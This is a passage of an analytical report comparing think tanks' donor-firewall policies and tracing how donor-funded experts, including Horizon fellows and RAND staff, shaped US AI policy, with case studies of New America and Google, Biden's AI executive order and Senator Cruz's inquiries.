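A donor may ask to see a draft while the work is under way. This lets the donor correct a wrong figure, but also object to a conclusion before it is final. According to Truthdig's *Are Think Tanks as Independent as We Think?*, the 2016 New York Times investigation found that donors had seen drafts of studies and that their opinions had then helped shape the work. Leaked emails cited by the Human Rights Foundation show that Yousef Al Otaiba, the United Arab Emirates' ambassador in Washington, had a chance to comment on a draft Atlantic Council report about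 American policy towards Iran. The council counted him among its "strategic partners", a term for large donors.

After the scholar finishes, reviewers check the work and someone decides whether to publish it. If managers make the final decision, the firewall may protect the think tank from the donor but not the scholar from a manager who is worried about the donor. The published report should name its funders.

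Staff may also have their own ties to a funder, so a firewall needs rules on when they must step aside. It needs a procedure for breaches too, so that a scholar who sees a donor interfere knows whom to tell.

### Four written policies compared

The table below draws on the four think tanks' current public policies. For RAND, these are its *Research Integrity* page, its answers to common questions and its *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022). "No public rule" means that the sources used for that think tank contain no rule on the point, though it may have an internal one.

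| Decision | Brookings | CNAS | CSET | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts a gift | Internal reviewers, who check every donor and the terms | CNAS, in a letter that reserves control of content | Nobody named; donors must respect its independence | No public rule |
| Who sets the question | Scholars, who have final authority over their work | CNAS, within the donor's wishes for the money | Staff, partly from policymakers' questions | Largely clients and grantmakers |
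| Whether donors see drafts | No public rule | No public rule | No public rule | No public rule |
| Who reviews the work | Internal quality reviewers | No public rule | No public rule | Quality reviewers, at the start, midway and at the end |
| Who has the last word on content | The scholar | CNAS | No public rule | No public rule |
| Whether each paper names its funder | Yes, if a specific donor paid for it | Not promised; CNAS lists donors yearly | Only as a remedy for a conflict | Yes |
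| When staff step aside | When they have a material interest in the outside party | No public rule | Case by case, after disclosure in an internal register | After project screening; details public for health research |
| What follows a breach | Discipline, up to dismissal | No public rule | No public rule | Details public for health research |

None of the four has a public rule on showing drafts to donors. Brookings comes closest, because its staff may not let any outside party try to influence a scholar's recommendations. That rule would presumably stop a scholar from softening a conclusion at a donor's request, but not from sending the donor a draft to check.

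Brookings has the most detailed rules on personal ties. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2025) requires employees to get written approval from a vice president and the general counsel's office before they take a job, payment or board seat from an organisation that directly funds their work. They may not keep speaking fees from such a funder. A scholar who sits on a foundation's board must normally step aside when the foundation considers a grant to Brookings. The chair of Brookings' board decides whether its president may take an outside post.

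Matheny joined Anthropic's trust in 2023 while he was president of RAND. Under these rules, he would have needed the chair's approval first. RAND did its own review of the seat, but Politico did not report who carried it out.

Brookings sets an oddly high ownership threshold. A stake counts as a "material interest" only if it exceeds 5 percent of a company, so a scholar's 1 percent stake in Anthropic, worth about $17.5 billion after its first day of trading, would not count. She would still have to disclose the shares under the broader rule against anything that appears to sway her judgement. RAND's threshold for health research is $5,000 of shares.

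That figure comes from RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* (2026), a procedure that RAND wrote to comply with a federal regulation. Administrators compare researchers' interests with each project every quarter. If RAND finds a breach, it has 120 days to determine whether the breach biased the research, and it must tell the funding agency if so. These are the only published rules in the table that set out how to find damage after a breach.

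But the procedure applies only to government-funded health research, and it does not count the salary that RAND pays its own staff as a financial interest. An analyst whose whole salary comes from one foundation's grant therefore does not have to declare that salary. Conflict rules of this kind cover a researcher's outside interests, whereas critics of AI-risk philanthropy worry mainly about the grants that fund the job itself.

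CNAS has a simple safeguard that others could copy. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, everyone who gives $250 or more receives a letter stating that CNAS keeps full control of any content the money pays for. CNAS also promises to spend donors' gifts "in accordance with their wishes". It can keep both promises if the donor picks the subject and CNAS decides what to write about it.

CNAS does not promise to name the funder on every paper. This matters more now than it did in 2021, when Open Philanthropy's known funding there was modest. CNAS lists Coefficient Giving among its four largest donors for the year to September 2025, beside Amazon, Northrop Grumman and a Pentagon office. Each gave at least $500,000, close to 4 percent of CNAS's 2023 budget, and possibly much more, because their donation band has no upper limit. Responsible Statecraft's *American primacy on the menu for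 big industry donors at CNAS* (2021) had already raised the issue over other donors, complaining that the think tank was not always open about the funding behind positions that suited its corporate supporters.

RAND promises to disclose who funded its published research. If the money came from a discretionary gift, a note could truthfully credit "philanthropic contributions" without naming anyone. That would meet the promise only in form, so readers can check whether the note names the donor.

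### What the spokespeople claimed

In 2023, Politico asked three think tanks about Open Philanthropy's money, and their answers varied in strength. Tessa Baker of CSET made the broadest claim, that the centre kept "complete and independent discretion" over both its projects and its recommendations. CSET's written policy supports her claim about projects, and Open Philanthropy's general support made that discretion easier to maintain.

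RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, claimed less. The strict guidelines he cited covered only RAND's "analysis or outcomes", and he added that the year's gifts had no bearing on its recommendations. He did not claim that funders had no say over topics, which would have contradicted RAND's public statement that its topics and questions are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests". In the remarks Politico printed, Alexa Whaley of CNAS did not address donor influence and only repeated two points of the written policy, almost word for word.

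Another difficulty is that RAND's promises of review and funder disclosure cover research and publications, but a think tank can also influence a bill through an email that is neither. In the spring of 2023, Jeff Alstott of RAND circulated a licensing plan. He told recipients that it was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep it, and his name, off the public internet, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Hiday said that Alstott asked for this because the document was unfinished. That may be true, but congressional staff had reportedly already received it.

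### New America and Google, 2017

The best-documented test of a firewall between donors and research took place at New America, a Washington think tank founded in 1999. Google, its executive chairman Eric Schmidt and his family foundation had given the think tank about $21 million over the years. Schmidt had chaired its board for eight years, and its main conference room was called the Eric Schmidt Ideas Lab. New America's Open Markets programme studied monopolies, and its director, Barry Lynn, was a prominent critic of Google.

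Washingtonian (2018) reported that companies supplied only 12 percent of New America's revenue in 2016, up from 5 percent in 2014. But New America had no endowment, and its leaders privately expected its net assets to fall by $11 million in 2017, so it would have been a bad time to upset a large donor.

The first clash came in June 2016, when Open Markets held a conference on monopolies with Senator Elizabeth Warren as the main speaker. Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's president, was about to meet Google's chief lobbyist and wanted to know why nobody had warned the company. Lynn replied that his team did not normally alert companies to its events, and that this one had been announced publicly. He had discouraged Warren from giving the speech at New America's annual conference, to avoid making his superiors uncomfortable. Slaughter wrote back that he was "imperilling funding for others"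 and that she was trying to expand the relationship with Google. The Intercept (2017) obtained Lynn's side of the correspondence after New America had released only Slaughter's.

On 27 June 2017 the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Lynn posted a statement of about 150 words praising the fine and urging American regulators to follow. According to Lynn, Schmidt then told Slaughter that he was displeased. The statement disappeared from New America's website and returned a few hours later. Two days after the fine, Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets would have to leave.

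She gave Lynn two months to turn the programme into a separate organisation and proposed that neither side disparage the other. Lynn instead took the story to the New York Times, which published it on 30 August. New America dismissed him the same day, and his whole team left with him.

Slaughter denied that Google had caused any of this. New America (2017) blamed Lynn's "repeated refusal to adhere to New America's standards of openness and institutional collegiality". *How funder pressures can torpedo the credibility of research* (Bruckner, 2017) quotes an essay in which Slaughter explained the missing statement. She had wanted to review it and send it to Google herself before it was published, but it went up while she was still discussing it with Lynn by phone. She considered advance notice to a funder a "defensible minimum courtesy".

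Jonathan Soros, a co-chair of New America's board, wrote that neither Google nor Schmidt had threatened funding or asked for changes to the research, according to the Benton Institute's *New America Chair Says Google Didn’t Prompt Critic’s Ouster*. Soros also disclosed that Schmidt had asked to give up his title of chairman emeritus, as Christine Rosen reported in the Washington Examiner's *The Do-Not-Think Tank* (2017). Rosen had resigned her New America fellowship over the affair.

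Some evidence supports New America's side. Open Markets had criticised large companies from inside the think tank for years, and New America had helped pay for a book by Franklin Foer that attacked Silicon Valley. Rosen, who was not sympathetic to New America, wrote that she had never felt pressure to soften her own scepticism about technology. A consultant hired by the board interviewed nearly 40 people and found that most of those he asked did not blame funders for Lynn's departure.

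New America's decision to remove everyone else in Open Markets is harder to explain. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* objected that a think tank dismisses the person if it has a personnel problem, and spins the group off on good terms if it has a problem with the programme. New America was instead sending junior researchers away under Lynn, whom its president, Slaughter, accused of dishonesty. Slaughter's emails are also awkward for her, because a year before the dismissal she had tied Lynn's work to the risk of losing money from Google.

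Google may well have made no threat. Slaughter could see the danger to New America's budget without one, and a manager who acts on such a fear serves the donor's interests without being asked.

New America's firewall did not cover the Open Markets dispute, which was about when Open Markets could publish and whether its staff could stay. New America's spokesman said in 2017 that supporters had no influence over research design, methods, analysis or findings, and nobody has shown that a donor changed any of these. New America's *Gift Guidelines* now reserve editorial content and personnel decisions to New America, the same powers Slaughter used in the dispute.

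Other think tanks' rules would have helped Lynn only a little. At CNAS, management could have taken down the statement without breaking any published rule. At Brookings, the scholar's right to the "final word" should have kept the statement online. But Brookings says its published policies create no legal or contractual rights, so he could not have relied on them to keep his job.

After the dispute, New America began publishing the amount and purpose of every donation, set up a committee on reputation and risk, and told donors more clearly that it would keep editorial control. Watchdogs praised the new openness, but Google's support had never been secret. The staff committee that reviewed the rules chose not to adopt a policy on warning donors about unwelcome work, and Slaughter later told Washingtonian that no such rule had ever existed. Lynn had therefore lost his post partly over an unwritten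 expectation, and his former colleagues still don't know exactly what New America expects of them.

### The concern inside RAND

In December 2023 Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that RAND staff had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI. He had also obtained a recording of a meeting at which other employees questioned RAND's work on AI. Schreckinger (2023) interviewed him about it in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*. Some employees feared that RAND had become a vehicle for the ideas of effective altruism since taking Open Philanthropy's money. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and worries a great deal about AI catastrophe.

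RAND said the funding did not influence the substance of its recommendations. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the employees' complaint, because they were worried about what RAND had chosen to work on and whose ideas it was bringing into government. Bordelon believed that Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions beyond naming an area. He thought this made the money hard to refuse, and said that people in Washington who doubted the focus on catastrophe had become reluctant to criticise it on the record.

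The recording is evidence that the dispute existed, but it is unclear how many RAND employees shared the concern. There is no public sign that RAND changed its rules in response. Matheny left Anthropic's trust that December, but this did not change the rules for anyone else. RAND last revised its research standards in 2022, before the large gifts began, and the conflict procedure of July 2026 covers only health research.

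### What a firewall cannot stop

A donor can change what a think tank produces without limiting any scholar's freedom. Suppose a think tank has ten AI researchers, four studying catastrophic risks and six studying bias and privacy. A donor then funds ten more researchers to study catastrophic risks. All twenty follow the evidence and publish what they find, but the share studying catastrophic risks has risen from 40 to 70 percent. An official who reads the think tank's reports may conclude that experts have grown more worried about catastrophe, even though only the funding has changed.

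Scholars can also avoid a subject without being asked. Rosen cites a professor who told an NPR reporter that he had considered studying the American law that shields internet companies from liability for what their users post, but decided not to because he received money from Google. No reviewer could have caught this, since there was no draft. Studies of self-censorship try to measure how common such choices are.

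The third gap is hiring, which the Quincy Institute includes in what it calls "perspective filtering". Founders Pledge notes that Matheny worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied threats to human survival, before he founded CSET. Alstott had worked with Matheny in the White House, and Politico described both men as well known among effective altruists. The explanation may be innocent, since few people outside this circle were working on catastrophic AI risk when the think tanks looked for specialists. Either way, such hiring extends the selection effect from the president to his staff. Conflict forms cover payments, shares and board seats but not beliefs, and asking staff about their beliefs would create a worse problem than it solved.

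Defenders of think tanks reply that all funded research has these limits. Bruckner, who worked with Transparify, wrote that academics who think themselves immune "live in a fantasyland". He also doubted that refusing corporate money would help, since the king of Morocco could give as an individual or through his embassy, a state company or that company's foundation. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy made a narrower defence, telling Politico that the organisation funded many people who did not particularly share its concerns about catastrophe. That would reduce the filtering if the sums were large enough to matter.

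The defenders are right that these limits affect every funded researcher, but some kinds of funding make them more serious. When the US Air Force commissions a study from RAND, it both chooses the question and uses the answer, so it suffers if it asks the wrong thing. When a foundation pays for advice to Congress, it chooses the subject, but Congress relies on the result. The number of funders also matters. If one of fifty donors with different interests leaves a question unfunded, another will probably fund it, but a question neglected by the main funder of a field may remain unstudied.

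### What a stronger policy would add

Clifton and Freeman (2021), in *Restoring Trust in the Think Tank Sector*, propose that think tanks flag a possible conflict whenever a donor stands to gain from a paper, even if the donor did not pay for it. Their examples include the Heritage Foundation, which received at least $5.8 million from a Korean arms manufacturer while its experts promoted one of the company's weapons. Under this rule, a CNAS paper on regulating AI companies would have to mention Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Scale AI, all of which gave in the year to September 2025. It should also mention Coefficient Giving, which has an interest in the policy itself. Readers could start to skip a list that long, so it would help to state how much each donor gave and which recommendation might benefit that donor.

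Brookings (2025) requires outside authors to file a disclosure form with every piece they submit, whatever its length. The form covers the author's interests, but a similar one could cover the institution's.

A written rule would settle whether donors may see drafts or get advance warning of reports, which New America left open. Donors could receive a report when the public does. A scholar who needs a donor to check a fact could send only the relevant passage and keep the reply on file. Slaughter's courtesy to donors would then not harm the scholar, because the donor could complain only after publication.

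Scholars also need protection after a complaint. A think tank could require board members with no tie to the donor to approve any dismissal that follows a complaint. This rule might not have saved Lynn's job, since New America's board stood by its president, Slaughter, but she would have had to justify the dismissal to those members beforehand.

The choice of questions is harder to protect, though a think tank can set money aside for this purpose. If RAND reserved a tenth of its $32 million in AI gifts for questions proposed by its own researchers and chosen by a panel that excluded the president, $3.2 million would go to subjects that neither the president nor the donor had picked. This would resemble RAND's existing practice of using donations and its modest endowment for work that is too new or too urgent to attract clients.

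Congress is unlikely to impose such rules. After the New America dispute, legal experts told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that it would be very hard to separate independent studies from work done on a donor's behalf. They also said new disclosure rules might have to cover all nonprofits to avoid accusations of singling out a few. Even without a law, a think tank that wants readers to trust its firewall can, for example, report each year how many gifts it refused, how many donors complained about its work and what it did about any breach.

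## How to follow funded experts into government

A firewall protects the research that a think tank publishes. But a donor-supported expert can also spend a year in a senator's office or a federal agency, where she may brief her boss or draft a clause without publishing anything. Think-tank rules then matter less than the government's own, which depend on how she got the position.

| Route | Who pays the expert | Who supervises | What the public can learn |
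|---|---|---|---|
| Senate fellowship | Outside sponsor | The senator or committee | Sponsor and pay, from a form |
| House fellowship | Outside sponsor | The member or committee | No form on sponsor or pay |
| Assignment to a federal agency | The agency, the home employer or both | The agency | Nothing automatic; the agency keeps a written agreement |
| Help with drafting | Usual employer | Usual employer | Nothing, unless it counts as lobbying |
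| Testimony | Usual employer | Nobody in government | In the House, some federal and foreign money |

Testimony is the easiest route to follow because it usually happens in public. The heads of RAND and CSET, Jason Matheny and Dewey Murdick, appeared at the hearing recorded in the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The House's disclosure form did not require either man to mention Open Philanthropy. That September, Murdick and RAND's Jeff Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about long-term AI risks. Senator Mitt Romney told Politico that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

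### Fellowships in Congress

The House has banned private supplements to its members' office budgets since 1977. The commission that proposed the ban concluded that no company or other outside party should pay for the House's official business, according to a 1990 letter in the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022). The ban covers free labour as well as cash. Fellowships are exempt if they mainly educate the fellow and give no undue advantage to special interests.

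An office should not assign a fellow any duties that would benefit her sponsor, even indirectly. In the House Ethics Committee's example, a scientist paid by a pharmaceutical company may work for the Science Committee for a year if she stays away from legislation that would directly benefit the company. But fellows paid by outside sponsors are not House employees, so the Ethics Committee can't strictly enforce House rules against them. It recommends that offices ask these fellows to agree to behave properly.

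The Senate also considers who funds the sponsor. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* bars a fellow whose funding comes primarily from "a single company, individual, or industry" from working on issues related to that funder's interest.

A senator who supervises a fellow paid from outside the Senate must file a public report, the Senate Ethics Committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), giving the sponsor's name and the fellow's pay. The first report is due once the fellow has worked for more than four weeks, and further reports are due every quarter and when the fellow leaves.

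Many of these reports have been incomplete or missing. POGO's *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* examined all 2,014 Senate fellowship forms on file in April 2016. About 27 percent omitted the source of the fellow's pay, and 24 percent omitted the amount. The engineers' association IEEE-USA listed 87 past congressional fellows, a little under half of them in Senate offices. POGO found no paperwork for 76 percent of the Senate fellows on that list. The House kept no records. A later review, POGO's *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, again found potential conflicts of interest.

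### What the Intergovernmental Personnel Act covers

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) lets staff of universities and nonprofits work temporarily in federal agencies. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* stated that the act also lets nonprofits such as Horizon pay fellows on Capitol Hill. That claim is almost certainly wrong about the offices of senators and representatives.

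The U.S. Code's *Title 5* lists the federal bodies that may take part in Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignments. They include executive agencies, the courts and a few parts of the legislative branch, such as the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden. Members' offices and committees are not on the list. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, may add "similar agencies", but a senator's personal office has little in common with those listed. Horizon's congressional fellows therefore fall under House and Senate ethics rules instead. Someone who wants to know who pays a Senate fellow can ask for the supervisor's report, since there is probably no IPA agreement.

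According to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a federal agency and an expert's home employer sign a written agreement that covers the expert's duties, supervision and pay during the assignment. The assignment can last for two years, and the agency may extend it for two more. The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost. OPM advises that whichever side benefits more should pay the larger share, unless it can't afford to. By this reasoning, when an agency pays nothing for a donor's fellow, either the agency is short of money or the fellow's sponsor benefits more than the government does.

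People on assignment must obey the same conflict-of-interest law as other federal officials, and for them it also covers their home employer's financial interests. It apparently does not cover the interests of the employer's donors, such as a foundation that pays for most of a university centre.

OPM also requires the person to have worked for the home employer for at least 90 days in a career position. That rule fits a professor on leave much better than someone a nonprofit recruits to send to an agency. This doesn't show that Horizon broke the rule, because it could employ fellows for 90 days before placing them, and agencies have other legal ways to bring in outsiders.

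Nobody keeps a complete count of these assignments. Agencies have not had to send their agreements to OPM since 1997. Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* cites a 2022 finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that OPM did not know how often agencies used the programme.

### Horizon's fellows

Horizon's founders began the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, before they had their own legal entity. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, told Politico that even then his organisation played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows.

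The published selection criteria have since changed. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy offered to consider people who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks" and in technology's long-term effects. It also wrote there that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. By October 2023, Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer had this language, and both organisations denied screening anyone for beliefs about long-term AI risk.

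Those statements can all be true. An applicant can be interested in catastrophic risk and think it exaggerated, but people who choose to study a danger tend to take it seriously. An advertisement that mentions the donor's interests will therefore attract more applicants who agree with the donor, even if the selectors never ask about their views. Removing the words may have widened the pool, but it doesn't show whom Horizon picked from it. Comparing the views of applicants and fellows would be better evidence.

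In 2023, current and former Horizon fellows were working at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, and for senators from both parties. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reported nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The article also repeats Politico's mistake about the IPA. Think tanks that have taken fellows include RAND and the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative institution.

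The Examiner's count of 15 congressional placements spans more than one class and excludes placements at agencies and think tanks, so it doesn't measure Horizon's current size.

The same article links some fellows to export controls that restrict sales of advanced chips to China, a policy many effective altruists support. Horizon's profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee mentions her work "supporting export controls". Another fellow studied the subject at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls. Both then received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority for top chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped.

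This is weak evidence of a donor's influence. National security hawks who have never heard of effective altruism want the same controls, and Banks may have chosen a fellow who could help with what he already planned to do. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some fellows were sceptical of both export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against heavy AI regulation. The job offers are better evidence of lasting influence, because a donor who pays for one year may help start a twenty-year government career.

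### Older fellowships and Eric Schmidt's network

Horizon and Open Philanthropy both defended the fellowship by pointing to older programmes, including TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, and the fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The AAAS comparison helps them in one respect, because if Levine's account is right, Open Philanthropy had less control over who became a fellow than AAAS sponsors do. Sponsors such as IEEE-USA and the American Chemical Society recruit and choose their own fellows, and AAAS helps those fellows find a congressional office.

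The AAAS programme has been sending scientists to Congress for decades. Cynthia Robinson, who directed it, told POGO that fellows "have to be free agents" and that sponsors could not dictate their work. Even so, a fellow sponsored by IEEE-USA helped to promote a senator's bill on refuelling and charging stations for clean vehicles. The bill closely matched the association's published recommendations. This is another example of the selection effect, since the association did not need to instruct a fellow who had applied partly because he wanted to work on climate change.

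Fellows from government contractors had clearer conflicts of interest. The company that managed Oak Ridge National Laboratory paid a fellow $168,000 a year while he worked for Senator Lamar Alexander, who led the subcommittee that set the laboratory's budget. During that time, Alexander secured an exemption for the Energy Department's laboratories from a law on wasteful computer spending. The fellow's exact role in the exemption is unclear, but the company's interest in it is much more obvious than Moskovitz's interest in a biosecurity fellow's work.

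AAAS has the advantage of many sponsors. If one learned society withdraws, only the fellowships it sponsors end, whereas Horizon's first class depended on a single donor. Whether TechCongress is closer to AAAS or to early Horizon depends on how many donors provide most of its money.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, took a more direct route into the executive branch. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt's philanthropic initiative, Schmidt Futures, indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff while he worked at the White House science office. Aidinoff later became the office's chief of staff, and other employees there had similar arrangements. Schmidt was also a large investor in AI companies. Axios reported that technology executives had helped fund dozens of science jobs in the Biden administration through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA).

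Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Open Philanthropy was using "the same playbook". The method is similar, but Schmidt's money helped staff an office that was then working on algorithmic discrimination, the kind of present-day harm that Venkatasubramanian and other critics accuse Open Philanthropy of pushing aside. An official who objects to privately funded salaries in government should object in both cases.

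### Stretton, Skaggs and the replies

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight wants to keep fellows from working on any issue in which their funder has a policy interest. He added that they should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers on topics where their backers might gain. Open Philanthropy's website had listed "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues" among the things its fellows would do.

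The Senate's rule on fellows with one main funder partly matches Stretton's position. If Good Ventures supplied, for example, 80 percent of Horizon's money in a given year, a strict reader could say that Horizon's Senate fellows should not have worked on AI, because a couple who cared a great deal about AI policy funded most of their pay.

The words "individual" and "interest" in the rule make this uncertain. "Individual" may not cover a foundation, even one that a single couple finances. The version of the rule that POGO quoted from the Senate's ethics manual has no comma after "individual", so the ban covers an "individual company or industry" and may not apply to a rich person at all. "Interest" could mean only a financial stake, or it could include a cause. The Senate Ethics Committee could settle both points with a sentence of guidance.

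Under Stretton's stricter version, Horizon's fellows would be of little use to the offices that host them, which want them for their understanding of AI or biosecurity, because they could not work on either. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that government should ideally have its own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower it, and that he hoped fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary. Until then, limiting how much of a fellowship one donor may fund would remove much of the danger and keep the expertise. Horizon now says that its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum, and it could support that claim by publishing each donor's share.

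David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that "there should be full disclosure of where these folks are coming from." He thought that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, and compared it to a pro-Israel lobby funding foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a foundation that seemed independent.

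"Mask" is too strong, since Open Philanthropy had published its grant for the first class. But Skaggs identified a real gap in the Senate's form, which has a space for the sponsoring organisation but not for its donors. Most readers would learn nothing about Moskovitz from an accurate entry that reads "Horizon Institute for Public Service". The gap already existed in the 1990s, when the forms for a fellow from Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, named only the University of California's regents, who managed the laboratory.

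Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was not for pursuing particular policy goals and that fellows held diverse views on AI's dangers. He also said Horizon did not direct them to particular offices. The host offices mostly stressed that elected members or senior staff made the decisions. Senator Martin Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior aides. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had little to do with AI policy. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow, whom the committee had since hired, had worked mainly on the CHIPS and Science Act.

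Senator Richard Blumenthal's office was less forthcoming about its fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. A spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with Blumenthal's plan to license AI companies, and said only that the senator made his own decisions. No doubt he did, but senators choose among options their staff give them, and the public has a fair interest in knowing who wrote those options.

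### RAND and the executive order

RAND staff helped write President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, without holding government posts. In December 2023, Politico reported that a senior information scientist and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. Senator Ted Cruz cited this account in his letter to RAND, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). RAND's spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a recommendation can take the form of draft text.

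At an internal meeting that October, Matheny said that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week.

Section 4 of the order, which dealt with safety, directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop safety standards. It also required companies building the most powerful general-purpose models to report to the government on their training and safety tests, and owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters. Cruz wrote that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to the Senate in September. The White House was probably well into drafting by then, since Biden signed the order only six weeks later. The match is consistent with the reports of RAND's involvement, but it is not enough to establish which of the six ideas came from RAND and which the White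 House already had.

RAND did not get everything it had argued for. The order made companies report their work, but Matheny and Alstott had also urged Congress to make them obtain licences. A president can issue such an order without a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it. Donald Trump did so within hours of taking office in January 2025, when Section 4 had been in force for just under 15 months. His administration complained of "unnecessarily burdensome requirements for companies", according to Fortune (2025).

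Advising the White House is ordinary work for RAND, and officials were free to reject its drafts. The weakness is disclosure. RAND names the funder in its reports, but it doesn't have to when it sends an official a draft clause, and the tax rule on foundation lobbying does not cover executive orders. Until a reporter obtained a recording, readers of the order could not have known that RAND, which had received large gifts from an AI-risk donor, had helped write it.

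### The House Science Committee's letter

The order's most lasting product was the AI Safety Institute at NIST, which was to develop tests for AI systems and give research grants to outside groups. On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director about those grants. They wanted NIST to award them openly and hold recipients to the usual scientific standards. They wrote that AI safety findings were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from answering expert criticism. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that they also feared paying for research hidden by corporate secrecy.

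DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) treated the Science Committee leaders' letter as being about RAND. The passages in the announcement by the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), name no think tank or donor. The letter also went out a day or two before Politico's story about RAND and the order, so the signers were not reacting to that story. They criticised the quality of a whole field, and their complaint would have applied equally to research without philanthropic funding. The committee had a Horizon fellow working on AI that autumn, and its leaders still criticised AI safety research.

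A NIST spokesperson said the agency would respond "through the appropriate channels", according to a WIRED article reposted by AIPressRoom. The signers had asked for a staff briefing, but nobody appears to have published an account of one.

They were not trying to close the institute. Ten weeks later, two of them led a request for $10 million to set it up, and a third joined them (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). The institute continued under the next president with a new name, CAISI. In January 2026, Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it and $55 million for NIST's other work on AI research and measurement (Fortune, 2026).

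### Cruz's letters to the agencies and RAND

Cruz began with the staff who carried out the order, writing on 1 July 2024 to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the Transportation Department and the National Science Foundation. The order had directed agencies to take more than 100 actions. By April the White House said that they had met every deadline so far, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI work. In the letter to the science foundation, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz asked who had done the rest of the work and suggested that agencies had relied on people paid by outside groups under the IPA.

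That was possible, but the numbers do not show it. Cruz himself listed other explanations, such as pausing other projects or giving existing staff more work. He also described the IPA as a way to get talent "at no cost" while avoiding oversight, but he noted in the same letter that the science foundation had asked Congress for money to support 1,630 IPA positions, so at least one agency was paying for many of its people.

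In his announcement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, Cruz blames technology companies, but the funders he names are two individuals, Schmidt and Moskovitz. He also names two officials who used to work at AI companies, Paul Christiano at NIST (formerly OpenAI) and Tantum Collins at the National Security Council (formerly Google DeepMind), but he identifies them only by those earlier jobs. Hiring officials from industry raises different questions from who pays them while they are in government.

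Cruz asked four agencies to list everyone on an IPA assignment or similar arrangement, describe their AI work and provide copies of their agreements by 15 July. Complete answers would have supplied the records that OPM lacked for those agencies.

In September Cruz wrote to Matheny, asking RAND to explain its part in the order, identify everyone who had worked on it and name any staff who had received pay from another organisation since January 2021. That last request would have revealed Horizon's fellows at RAND. Much of the letter, however, was about RAND's government contracts on misinformation, which Cruz regarded as support for censorship. Cruz also called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, which it has never been, and described Matheny as a current trustee of Anthropic nine months after he had stepped down.

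RAND's deadline was 27 September. Neither RAND nor any of the four agencies appears to have published a reply, and Cruz has released no findings. That November, he made his FARA complaint against a British AI group. He became the committee's chairman in January 2025, which gave him far more power to insist on answers, but by then Trump had cancelled the order. His office did not respond when a reporter asked about the IPA inquiry in 2026.

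### Ben Buchanan's move from CSET to the White House

The fullest record of a single IPA assignment in AI policy came from a newspaper's Freedom of Information Act request. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Ben Buchanan, who directed a project on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, joined the Biden White House. Matheny, who had founded CSET and was then a White House official, brought him in to work on AI policy. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month.

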